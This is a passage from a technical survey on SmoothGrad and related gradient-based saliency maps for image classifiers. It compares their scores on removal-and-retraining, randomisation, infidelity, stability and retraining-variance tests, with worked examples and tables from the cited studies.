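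The table gives their accuracies, in percent, on Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). SmoothGrad and its variants averaged 15 noisy copies, and each figure is the mean of five training runs. Lower is better in the removal columns, and higher is better in the keeping columns, where everything except the top tenth was blanked out.

| Ranking of pixels | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 10% kept | Food 101, top 90% removed | Food 101, top 10% kept |
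|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.12 | 37.24 | 68.37 | 68.13 |
| Edge filter | 44.33 | 44.81 | 69.58 | 69.08 |
| Plain gradient | 56.08 | 57.51 | 78.36 | 78.82 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 64.64 | 83.14 | 83.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 55.32 | 8.34 | 73.05 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 55.03 | 15.69 | 74.24 |

Accuracy was 66.65% on Birdsnap and 84.54% on Food 101 with every pixel in place. Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy by less than two points on either dataset, whereas random removal lowered it by 29 and 16 points. Hooker and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is no better than a single gradient and often worse, even though it takes more computation. But SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random, and on ImageNet they lowered accuracy to 11.09% and 10.41%.

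### Why squaring changes the result

SmoothGrad's failure seems to have a lot to do with the sign of the gradient, since informative pixels seem to sit at both ends of its ranking. On Birdsnap, accuracy was 65.02% when the top 90% of pixels were removed, leaving the bottom 10%, and 64.64% when only the top 10% were kept. Keeping a random 10% gave only about 38%.

This is expected when pixels are ranked by signed values. The most negative derivatives rank last, even though a pixel with a strongly negative derivative matters as much as one with a strongly positive one. Squaring moves both kinds to the top. Hooker and colleagues point out that, for a single map, squaring ranks pixels the same way as taking absolute values, and suggest that the size of a gradient may be a better indicator of importance than its direction.

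But squaring a single gradient made it only slightly better than random. The large gain came from squaring and averaging together, and Hooker and colleagues leave the reason to future work. A simple model reproduces the pattern. Suppose the derivatives at object pixels vary between noisy copies with mean zero and standard deviation 2, and those at background pixels with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The network is then more sensitive to the object, but in no consistent direction. With 15 independent copies, the chance that a randomly chosen object pixel ranks above a randomly chosen background pixel is:

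| Ranking | Chance that the object pixel ranks higher |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 50% |
| SmoothGrad | 50% |
| Square of the plain gradient | 70% |
| Square of the SmoothGrad average | 70% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 99% |
| VarGrad | 99% |

Averaging signed derivatives shrinks the values for object and background pixels by the same factor, so the two groups overlap as much as before. A single squared derivative ignores the sign but varies too much to rank pixels reliably. The average of 15 squares is close to 4 for object pixels and 1 for background pixels, and the two groups barely overlap. This example assumes that derivatives are independent and average exactly zero, and real derivatives meet neither condition. But Hooker and colleagues report that the mean gradient appeared much smaller than the mean squared gradient in many images, which is also why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad gave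 such similar results.

VarGrad succeeds even though it gives a score of zero to any pixel whose effect is perfectly steady. This suggests that in these networks the gradient fluctuates most at the pixels that carry information about the class. If so, the fluctuation that SmoothGrad averages away would help show where the network is sensitive, though not whether a pixel's effect is positive or negative.

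The name "SmoothGrad-Squared" can mislead, because the order of squaring and averaging matters a lot. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines it as the square of the average, for which the model above gives 70%, not 99%. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) treats squaring and multiplication by the input as separate options, which gives four versions of SmoothGrad, and a result for one version is weak evidence about the others.

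### Objections to removal and retraining

As in Kim and colleagues' test, the retrained network may use different pixels from the original one. If a classifier recognises a bird by its beak alone, a new network trained on images without the beak may be just as accurate, because it can learn to use the wings. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative, and that testing several levels of removal should reveal redundant features. A large drop is therefore easier to interpret than a small one.

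*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, a bird-shaped hole still shows the outline of a bird. This may partly explain SmoothGrad's near-perfect accuracies, because the pattern of surviving pixels comes from a network already trained to recognize the classes. The same effect would raise SmoothGrad-Squared's accuracies, which makes its low accuracies more striking.

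The shape of the removed area is a further problem. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a network can fill in scattered gaps from what surrounds them, but not a solid hole. Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad removed whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. This difference could also explain why the order is reversed in the columns for keeping, where SmoothGrad does better than SmoothGrad-Squared. A scattered tenth of a photograph may show more of the bird than a solid tenth. Hooker and colleagues prefer the removal version because it separates the methods more clearly.

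Both of their controls, random pixels and an edge filter, produce scattered or thin patterns. A solid blob in the middle of each photograph would be a tougher control, since photographers tend to put the subject there. Without it, we can't tell how much of SmoothGrad-Squared's advantage comes from identifying the pixels the network responds to and how much from removing a solid region near the centre. Ranking pixels by the absolute value of the SmoothGrad average would be equally useful, showing how much of SmoothGrad's poor score is due to the sign.

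### Randomising the network

A map can't explain what a network has learned if it stays the same when that knowledge is gone. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests this by changing the training labels as well as the weights. For the label test, it compares maps from networks trained on the correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad maps both differed substantially between the two groups of networks.

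For SmoothGrad under random weights, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, give figures. They randomised the final layer of a ResNet-50 and computed the rank correlation between the maps before and after:

| Map | With signs | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
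| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.16 | 0.62 |

Smoothing made little difference. All four methods pass when the maps keep their signs, but none passes convincingly when absolute values are used. In that case, SmoothGrad maps are slightly more similar to their randomised versions than plain gradient maps are. This is probably because a random final layer changes which features count for or against the class but not the features themselves, so the signs are scrambled while the network still responds to much the same parts of the image.

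Even a completely untrained network can produce a plausible map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* works this out for a network with one 3 × 3 filter w, followed by ReLUs and a sum over all positions. The derivative at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights whose ReLUs are on:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l} \, w_{kl}$$

Here a is 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. In a uniform area, all the nearby ReLUs are in the same state, so neighbouring pixels get the same derivative. At an edge, some are on and others are off, so the derivative changes and the edge shows up in the map. SmoothGrad's maps of this network also trace edges. A clean outline of an animal may therefore come from the architecture and the photograph, with no contribution from training.

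*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the data, which calls into question how much the test can prove. The paper uses images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these tasks, both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from the ones they produced for a random network. Guided Backprop, which is known for failing the original test, therefore passed this version.

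*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the test's result also depends on how the experimenter randomises the weights. It suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradient. A map could then change because its noise changed, even if it contained little information about the trained network. Even a procedure that drew new random numbers for each network would pass. The test can identify a map that ignores the weights, but it can't show that a noisy map is informative or that smoothing has improved it.

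### Infidelity and sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues also propose two measures of their own, and argue that smoothing can improve both. The first, infidelity, checks whether the map predicts how the score responds to a change I in the image:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi) = E_I\Big[ \big( I^\top \Phi(x) - [f(x) - f(x - I)] \big)^2 \Big]$$

Multiplying the map Φ by the change gives the predicted drop in the score, and the bracket contains the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two. The second measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest distance between the map for an image and the map for any other image within a small radius of it. Low sensitivity alone doesn't show that a map is good, because a map that is the same for every image has a sensitivity of zero.

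Infidelity depends heavily on the changes one chooses. Take the score x + 0.02 sin(100x) again, at x = 0, where the plain gradient is 3 and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.03 gives 1.02. Lowering the pixel has these effects:

| Change in the pixel | Actual drop in the score | Predicted by the plain gradient | Predicted by SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0010 |
| 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.300 | 0.102 |

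The plain gradient is right about the tiny change and badly wrong about the larger one, and for SmoothGrad it is the other way round. Yeh and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is the best possible explanation in the limit of infinitesimal changes to single pixels. For changes of other kinds, they derive the map with the lowest infidelity, which one can write as

$$\Phi^* = \big( E[I I^\top] \big)^{-1} E\big[ I \, (f(x) - f(x - I)) \big]$$

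This is a least-squares fit of the change in the score to the change in the image. If I is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to SmoothGrad, written as a weighted average of scores. SmoothGrad therefore has the lowest possible infidelity when the test uses the same noise as the method, at least with unlimited samples.

The same dependence explains why published results seem to conflict. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* finds that stronger smoothing lowers fidelity, and *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* describes smoothing as reducing faithfulness. Both judge the smoothed map by its distance from the plain gradient, so their standard is the first row of the table. Yeh and colleagues use larger changes. All three can be right, and a user has to decide which size of change the explanation should cover.

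Their theorem gives a condition under which smoothing helps for a given set of changes. If k is the smoothing kernel and $\Phi_k$ the smoothed map, then

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, z) \, k(x, z) \, dz$$

$C_1$ is small if the score's response to the same change varies little between neighbouring images, compared with the errors of the maps there. $C_2$ is small if those errors have different signs and cancel. Averaging therefore helps if the maps fluctuate a lot around a function that behaves steadily, as in the sine example. The theorem assumes $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, but this is too loose, because the right-hand side is negative for any $C_1$ above 1/4 and infidelity can't be negative. The theorem also doesn't establish how often trained networks meet the condition, so this has to be tested experimentally.

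The next table shows how SmoothGrad changed the infidelity of two kinds of map. For the plain gradient, the test replaced the whole image with a noisy version of a blank one. For gradient times input, it blanked out random squares. The last column gives the infidelity of a map that Yeh and colleagues optimised for that row's test. Infidelity can be compared only within a row.

| Map and dataset | Sensitivity | Infidelity | Infidelity of the optimised map |
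|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, MNIST | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input, MNIST | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 | 0.46 |
| Gradient times input, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 | 2.27 |
| Gradient times input, ImageNet | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.04 |

Infidelity fell in every row, so smoothing did not trade faithfulness for stability in these tests. The improvement is large for handwritten digits but negligible for ImageNet photographs, which are closer to the images people want explained. On ImageNet, Guided Backprop scored 0.15 both with and without smoothing, better than SmoothGrad, despite its poor record in the randomisation test. The optimised map had low infidelity, as expected for a map fitted to the test, but it proves that a much better prediction of these changes was possible.

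### Tests with known relevant features

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether people could tell from the maps what a network was using. Each image had a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network had learned to rely on the picture and another on the caption. The researchers confirmed this by showing each network only the picture or only the caption. Sixteen people then looked at maps and guessed which half the network relied on.

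| Map | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Map optimised for infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Smoothing reduced infidelity by about a third, but people did no better than chance with the smoothed maps. With 16 people and two networks, there were 32 answers per method, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad differed by only one answer. The optimised map had a big advantage because the researchers computed it from changes to the left or right half of the image, so it was built for the exact question people had to answer. Even so, the experiment shows that a moderate reduction in infidelity need not make a map more useful.

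Zhang and colleagues built a network by hand to count pixels of certain exact colours, so they know which pixels matter. Their main analysis covers Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and several other methods but not SmoothGrad, though the network's design makes it possible to predict how SmoothGrad would behave. Each detector responds only if the red, green and blue values are all within one level of the target, on a scale from 0 to 255. If the image spans that whole scale, SmoothGrad's lowest recommended noise has a standard deviation of 25.5 levels. A value then stays within one level of its target about 3% of the time, and all three do so in about one in 33,000 noisy copies.

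With 50 copies, SmoothGrad would miss the detectors at almost every relevant pixel, and its output there would instead depend on how the network handles colours it was not designed for. The narrow tents decide the class in this example, so smoothing them away removes the explanation. Ordinary classifiers are not this brittle, since they can recognise slightly grainy photographs. But the example shows that SmoothGrad relies on the network's decisions staying the same when noise is added.

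DeepSHAP estimates how much each pixel contributes relative to reference images. Zhang and colleagues found that the size of its attributions identified the relevant pixels, but the sign often failed to distinguish positive contributions from negative ones. Similarly, in ROAR, the size of the gradient was more informative than its sign.

The hand-built network also allows a check on the usual tests, because the correct ranking of the methods is known. Zhang and colleagues computed the rank correlation between that ranking and the one each test produced:

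| Test | Network behaves erratically on unfamiliar colours | Network ignores unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Sensitivity-N resembles infidelity because it removes sets of pixels and compares the change in the score with the pixels' total attribution. Insertion was almost unrelated to the correct ranking when the network reacted to unfamiliar colours. Trained networks may well do the same, which weakens the evidence from Muzellec and colleagues, whose combined insertion and deletion score was slightly higher for SmoothGrad than for the plain saliency map.

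### Smoothing Grad-CAM

Researchers have added the same averaging to heatmaps. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023) lists Smooth Grad-CAM++, which applies SmoothGrad to a variant of Grad-CAM that weights positions unequally when averaging gradients, and SS-CAM, which smooths Score-CAM. Smoothing can improve heatmaps less than pixel-level maps, because Grad-CAM already averages the gradient over all positions and usually works at a late layer.

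Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Grad-CAM*, combine smoothing with an average over many baselines. Their method computes the feature-map weights from gradients along lines between the image and reference images drawn from the data, and smooths the result with random noise. They compared it with other heatmap methods on ImageNet photographs and VGG16:

| Method | Infidelity | Max-sensitivity | Sparseness |
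|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 8.12 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 7.98 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 7.50 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| HiResCAM | 5.73 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Expected Grad-CAM | 4.99 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

The comparison between Grad-CAM++ and Smooth Grad-CAM++ best isolates the effect of smoothing. Smoothing improved infidelity slightly but made the maps more than twice as sensitive to small changes in the image, though it is meant to make them less sensitive. Sampling error is one possible reason. If each map uses fresh random noise, two maps of the same image will differ a little, and this variation may outweigh the benefit of smoothing for a heatmap that was already stable.

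Expected Grad-CAM has the lowest infidelity, which is unsurprising because Buono and colleagues designed it to minimise that measure. The table does not show how much of the improvement comes from smoothing and how much from the reference images. HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and features position by position without smoothing, comes fairly close. Buono and colleagues also report the best insertion and deletion scores for their method, although they did not explicitly design it to optimise them.

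Some of the paper's other results are hard to use. For pixel flipping, a test related to deletion, the paper marks lower scores as better but treats Expected Grad-CAM's score, the highest of all, as a success. Integrated Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM work quite differently but have identical values in seven of eight columns, possibly because of a copying error.

### Where smoothing helps, by measure

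The results look less contradictory when sorted by what each measure favours:

| Measure | Effect of smoothing | What the measure favours |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the plain gradient | Always worse | No smoothing, by definition |
| Infidelity | Clearly better on MNIST, hardly at all on ImageNet | Averaging over changes like those in the test |
| Removal and retraining | Worse for signed averages, far better for averaged squares | Solid regions |
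| Keeping and retraining | Better for signed averages, slightly worse for averaged squares | Probably scattered pixels |
| Deletion and insertion | Slightly better | Deletion favours scattered pixels, insertion possibly connected patches |
| Random weights or labels | Little difference | Any map that changes, including pure noise |
| Localisation | Usually better | Maps that match what a person sees |
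| People guessing the relevant half | No detectable difference | Maps computed for the same two halves |

SmoothGrad does best in tests that use sizeable changes or require only that the map highlight the right region, though in Rao and colleagues' grid tests, blurring the finished map often localised better than SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad does not reliably show whether a pixel counts for or against the class. Averaging squared gradients ranks pixels much better in removal tests, but squaring removes the sign, so it cannot show this.

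Localisation comes closest to a test of faithfulness when the background carries no information about the class. On images like this, Bykov and colleagues found that SmoothGrad clearly improved localisation but hardly changed their separate measure of faithfulness. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* applies SmoothGrad with 50 copies and 10% noise to make its heatmaps less noisy and more visually appealing. The evidence for these visual improvements is much stronger than the evidence that smoothed maps better show what the network uses.

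## Are smoothed explanations stable across inputs and training runs?

An explanation map may change when the image barely changes, or when someone trains the same kind of network again. A doctor can do little with a map that highlights a different part of a scan after an invisible change to the image. But stability alone doesn't show that a map is a good explanation, because a map that was the same for every image and every network would also be stable.

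### Changing the map without changing the prediction

SmoothGrad made maps less sensitive to small image changes in three of the four tests by Yeh and colleagues. Plain maps fail badly on a harder test, a deliberate search for damaging changes. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for small changes to an image that alter its map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs with SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. A ReLU network's gradient stays constant until a unit switches on or off, so it can't guide the search. They therefore used SoftPlus units during the search, then checked the altered image on the original network. In one example, changing each colour value by at most 8 levels moved the brightest part of the map from a truck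 to the cloud above it.

Even after random changes of 8 levels, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. However, the overall shape of the maps stayed much the same. In a speckled map, neighbouring pixels can swap ranks while the same region stays bright. The directed changes, by contrast, moved the centre of the map. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

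Directed changes are so much stronger because images have so many pixels. For a smooth score S and a small change δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Take the simplest case, S = g(w · x), where g is a smooth curve and w has length 1. The relative change in the gradient is then

$$(w \cdot \delta)\, \frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

Suppose all d weights have the same size, $1/\sqrt{d}$, and δ changes every input value by ε. If the signs of the changes are random, w · δ is typically about ε in size. If they match the signs of the weights, w · δ is $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$, or 388 times as large for a 224 × 224 colour image. In this example, δ changes only the strength of the map, because the map's pattern is always w. It could move the bright region only if the network had at least two units with different weights.

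Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the new map in advance. Starting from an image x, they adjusted a copy x′ to minimise

$$\lVert h(x') - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the attribution method, $h^t$ the target map and $g$ the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output close to its original value. They made the map for a photograph of a dog match the map for a cat, and made another spell out that it had been manipulated. They tested six attribution methods on VGG-16, using 100 images for each. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. Three other architectures gave comparable results.

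Ghorbani and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the gradient is wrong. The gradient correctly gives the network's sensitivity at both images, and the network itself is fragile.

### Curved contours and softened ReLUs

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to curvature. All images with the same score form a surface, like a contour line around a hill, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the score unchanged and turns the gradient only where the surface bends. On a circular contour with a radius of 0.01, a step of 0.01 turns the gradient by 57 degrees. For networks with SoftPlus units, they prove that

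$$\lVert n(p) - n(q) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,q) \le \beta C\, d(p,q)$$

where n is the gradient scaled to length 1, d(p, q) is the distance between two nearby images along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature there and C depends on the weights. A ReLU network has flat pieces of contour that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite, so the bound promises nothing. A smaller β rounds the kinks and tightens the bound.

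They therefore propose replacing the ReLUs with SoftPlus units while computing the map, with β around 1. A single unit, ReLU(w · x), shows why this resembles SmoothGrad. Its gradient is w when the unit is on and zero when it is off. SmoothGrad multiplies w by the share of noisy copies that turn the unit on, and SoftPlus multiplies it by a similar S-shaped curve:

$$\text{SmoothGrad: } w\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot x}{\sigma \lVert w \rVert}\right) \qquad \text{SoftPlus: } \frac{w}{1 + e^{-\beta\, w \cdot x}}$$

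Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two curves nearly match when β = 1.7/(σ‖w‖). For example, SmoothGrad keeps 84% of w and SoftPlus keeps 85% at one standard deviation above the unit's threshold. Dombrowski and colleagues prove an exact match for noise that is almost Gaussian, but only for a network with one layer. The two methods gave similar-looking maps in deeper networks. SoftPlus needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy of the input.

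On manipulated images, stronger smoothing of either kind restored the original map, which suggests that the manipulation had exploited small-scale curvature in the score. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map instead. Both methods made such attacks substantially harder, to a similar degree, but not impossible.

### How fast can a smoothed map change?

With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad comes with a guarantee. When the image moves a little, the old and new clouds of noisy copies overlap, and the overlap contributes the same gradients to both averages. If the gradient is never longer than G, the smoothed map M satisfies

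$$\lVert M(x) - M(x') \rVert \le \frac{G}{\sigma}\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) derive a bound of this form in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, but their printed constant, G/(2σ), is too small. For the function |x|, G = 1, so the constant would be 0.5/σ, but the smoothed slope changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at zero. The proof's measure of the difference between two distributions is off by a factor of two, and correcting it gives G/σ.

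Doubling the noise halves the bound. The number of pixels affects the bound through the distance between the images. If every colour value in a 224 × 224 photograph changes by one level out of 255, the distance is 388/255, or about 1.5. With σ = 0.15, the bound then allows the map to change by about 10G. Two gradients no longer than G can never differ by more than 2G, so the bound gives no useful guarantee even for this invisible change. The two clouds of noisy copies hardly overlap, because their centres are ten standard deviations apart. SmoothGrad's greater stability on real photographs must depend on how trained networks behave, which only experiments can establish.

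The same paper connects SmoothGrad to LIME, a popular method that alters an input many times, records the outputs and fits a simple model to them. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a variant, C-LIME, that uses Gaussian noise and an ordinary linear fit. It omits LIME's distance weights, its preference for few features and its grouping of feature values into ranges. With unlimited samples, both methods give

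$$\Sigma^{-1}\, \mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$$

where a is a noisy copy of the input and Σ is the covariance of the noise. This is the least-squares slope that SmoothGrad estimates. C-LIME therefore has the same stability bound, and at the same noise level the two can disagree only because of sampling error.

### Sampling error

In practice SmoothGrad averages the gradients at n noisy copies of the input, and its root-mean-square error is at most G/√n. More noise tightens the stability bound, but it can also increase the sampling error, because the copies then come from a wider area with more varied gradients. The sampling error seems to have mattered more in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, where less noise gave stable maps with fewer samples. SmoothGrad's maps settled after about 200 samples and were more stable than C-LIME's. The networks had only ten units per hidden layer and were trained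 on tables with 2 to 15 features, so that number may not apply to photographs.

Binder and colleagues studied averages on photographs, comparing gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Their main LRP rule gives positive contributions a total weight of 1 + β and negative ones −β (a different β from SoftPlus's). They use Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of m maps misses the true value at a pixel by more than t with probability at most δ, where

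$$t = (z_{\max} - z_{\min}) \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

and $z_{\min}$ and $z_{\max}$ are the limits of the pixel's possible values. For gradients, the range between them grows with the network's weights. For LRP with β = 0, it is 1 whatever the weights are, since every share is positive and the shares add up to 1. With β = 1 it is still independent of the weights, but the bound on it grows fourfold with each layer and reaches 786,432 for ten layers.

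Even in the best case, the guarantee is weak. With β = 0, 50 copies and δ = 5%, t is 0.19, but the average relevance of a colour value is below 0.00001, because a total relevance of 1 is divided among about 150,000 values.

For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues computed two independent averages of squared gradients, the quantity that SmoothGrad-Squared averages, and two of LRP, then measured the distance between the averages in each pair. The table shows how many times larger this distance was for squared gradients than for LRP.

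| Network and LRP rule | Noisy copies | Raw maps | Maps scaled to equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, β = 0 | 25 | 447 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-50, β = 0 | 100 | 655 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50, β = 1 | 25 | 69 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-50, β = 1 | 100 | 102 | 1.3 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S, β = 0 | 25 | 2,378 | 3.3 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S, β = 0 | 100 | 3,560 | 4.9 |

LRP's advantage on the raw maps comes mostly from its smaller values. The ratios also rise with the number of copies, m, although in theory both errors shrink as 1/√m, which would keep the ratios constant. Assuming LRP's error halved between 25 and 100 copies, as predicted, the error of the squared gradients in ResNet-50 fell by only about a quarter. A few copies with extreme gradients may dominate the average, because squaring exaggerates them. The ratio for raw maps stayed near 338 for gradient times input, which involves no squaring.

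The most stable rule, β = 0, is also the closest to a constant map. Sixt and colleagues proved that maps for different classes converge when a rule keeps only positive contributions. Binder and colleagues themselves say that LRP's maps change so little when the network is randomised because LRP does not depend on the size of the weights.

### Maps from separately trained networks

Retraining causes much larger differences than these. Woerl and colleagues compared maps from 30 networks of nearly equal accuracy by calculating s, the size of the average map divided by the variation around it. The networks have s²/(1 + s²) of a typical map's squared size in common. For the input gradients of ResNet18 on Imagenette, s was 0.59, so the common share was only 26%.

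They repeated the measurement for other methods. In their test, SmoothGrad averaged Integrated Gradients maps, so the difference between the second and third rows is the effect of smoothing.

| Method | VGG19, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet101, CIFAR-10 | VGG19, Imagenette | ResNet18, Imagenette | ResNet101, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.436 | 0.555 | 0.435 | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
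| Integrated Gradients | 0.612 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients | 0.627 | 0.789 | 0.878 | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.612 | 1.112 | 0.680 | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.816 | 1.593 | 1.373 | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

Smoothing raised the ratio for all three networks on CIFAR-10 but for none on Imagenette. The SmoothGrad figures come from only 50 images per dataset, so small differences may be due to chance. In every case, though, the variation in the smoothed maps between networks was larger than what the maps had in common.

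The two Grad-CAM rows show the effect of layer position more clearly because they use the same method. The top layer gave more reproducible maps in all six cases. For ResNet18 on Imagenette, the common share was 58% at the intermediate layer and 85% at the top. As with localisation, the features differ between layers as well as the gradients, so steadier gradients may not fully explain the improvement.

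Comparing Grad-CAM with input gradients is less fair. Grad-CAM's maps have no negative values, so their values cannot cancel when averaged. Thirty maps of unrelated Gaussian noise would have a ratio of about 0.18, but setting their negative values to zero would raise it to about 0.71. VGG19's intermediate Grad-CAM maps, at 0.612 and 0.748, are close to 0.71, while the top-layer maps on Imagenette are well above it. A constant map would have an infinite ratio.

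To study architecture, Woerl and colleagues trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, with one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters, 20 networks for each combination. For input gradients, the ratio fell with depth and rose roughly with the square root of the width. They attribute the rise with width to averaging over more paths through the network. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling lowered the ratio the most. Greater depth does not make every method noisier. On Imagenette, ResNet101 had noisier input gradients than ResNet18 but more reproducible top-layer Grad-CAM maps.

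Three controls tested whether the training procedure was to blame. For initial weights and normalisation, the baseline was 0.694 instead of the table's 0.589:

- **Optimiser.** The main networks used Adam, a common training algorithm, with a fast learning-rate schedule. Thirty ResNet18 networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent scored 0.79. Woerl and colleagues consider this similar to 0.59, but it raises the common share from 26% to 38%, so the optimiser may matter.
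- **Initial weights.** Starting every network from the same weights raised the ratio from 0.694 to 0.830. More than half of a typical map still varied, which leaves the random choice of training batches as a major source.
- **Normalisation.** Replacing batch normalisation with instance normalisation, which treats each image separately, made almost no difference (0.694 against 0.702).

### Why averaging over inputs does not make networks agree

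Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same value in every training image, and a linear classifier with the score $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ has to learn weights that add up to 1. Each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount because the pixels are equal, so the difference between the weights keeps its random starting value. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.5) ends at (0.9, 0.1), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8).

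The two classifiers give every training image the same score, but the first depends mainly on one pixel and the second on the other. SmoothGrad correctly returns (0.9, 0.1) for the first and (0.2, 0.8) for the second, however many noisy copies it averages.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) describes this freedom more generally. If realistic images form a smooth surface in the space of all images, a function's values on that surface do not determine its derivatives perpendicular to it. Noisy copies lie off the surface, where the training data do not determine how a network behaves. Smoothing can still remove small-scale variations that differ between networks, which may explain the gains on CIFAR-10, but it preserves broad differences like the one between these two classifiers.

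### Averaging over networks

Averaging the maps of many training runs does remove such differences. If the starting weights average zero, the average map in the two-pixel example approaches (0.5, 0.5). The average of K gradients is the gradient of the average score,

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla f_k(x) = \nabla \left( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x) \right)$$

so this map explains an ensemble of networks. The variation shrinks as 1/√K. By the estimate of Woerl and colleagues, 30 networks improve the signal-to-noise ratio 5.5-fold, which would raise 0.59 to about 3.2.

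An average map suits a researcher who wants to learn about the disease rather than the network, but it can mislead someone debugging one network. If a camera fault blanks the first pixel, the classifier with weights (0.9, 0.1) loses 90% of its score, while the average map predicts a loss of 50%. An average map can also combine features that no single network uses together. If half the networks recognise a bird by its beak and half by its wings, the average map highlights both.

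Errors that all the networks share also remain after averaging, including any that come from the architecture or the training settings. The main drawback is having to train dozens of networks. When that is impossible, top-layer Grad-CAM is an option. Woerl and colleagues found it the least affected by retraining, though some of its maps still differed enough between networks to suggest different explanations.

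## Does the same problem arise in transformers?

Transformers also have unreliable gradients, but partly for other reasons. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a token, a vector of numbers. Attention layers replace convolutions and update each token with a weighted average over all tokens, using new weights for every image. Layer normalisation rescales each token to mean zero and standard deviation one. It recalculates the scale for every token, so it stays nonlinear after training, whereas batch normalisation uses fixed constants once training ends. Skip connections bypass every attention layer, which should slow shattering. Smooth functions such as GELU commonly replace the ReLU, so the gradient cannot jump where a ReLU would switch on or off, though it can still change steeply.

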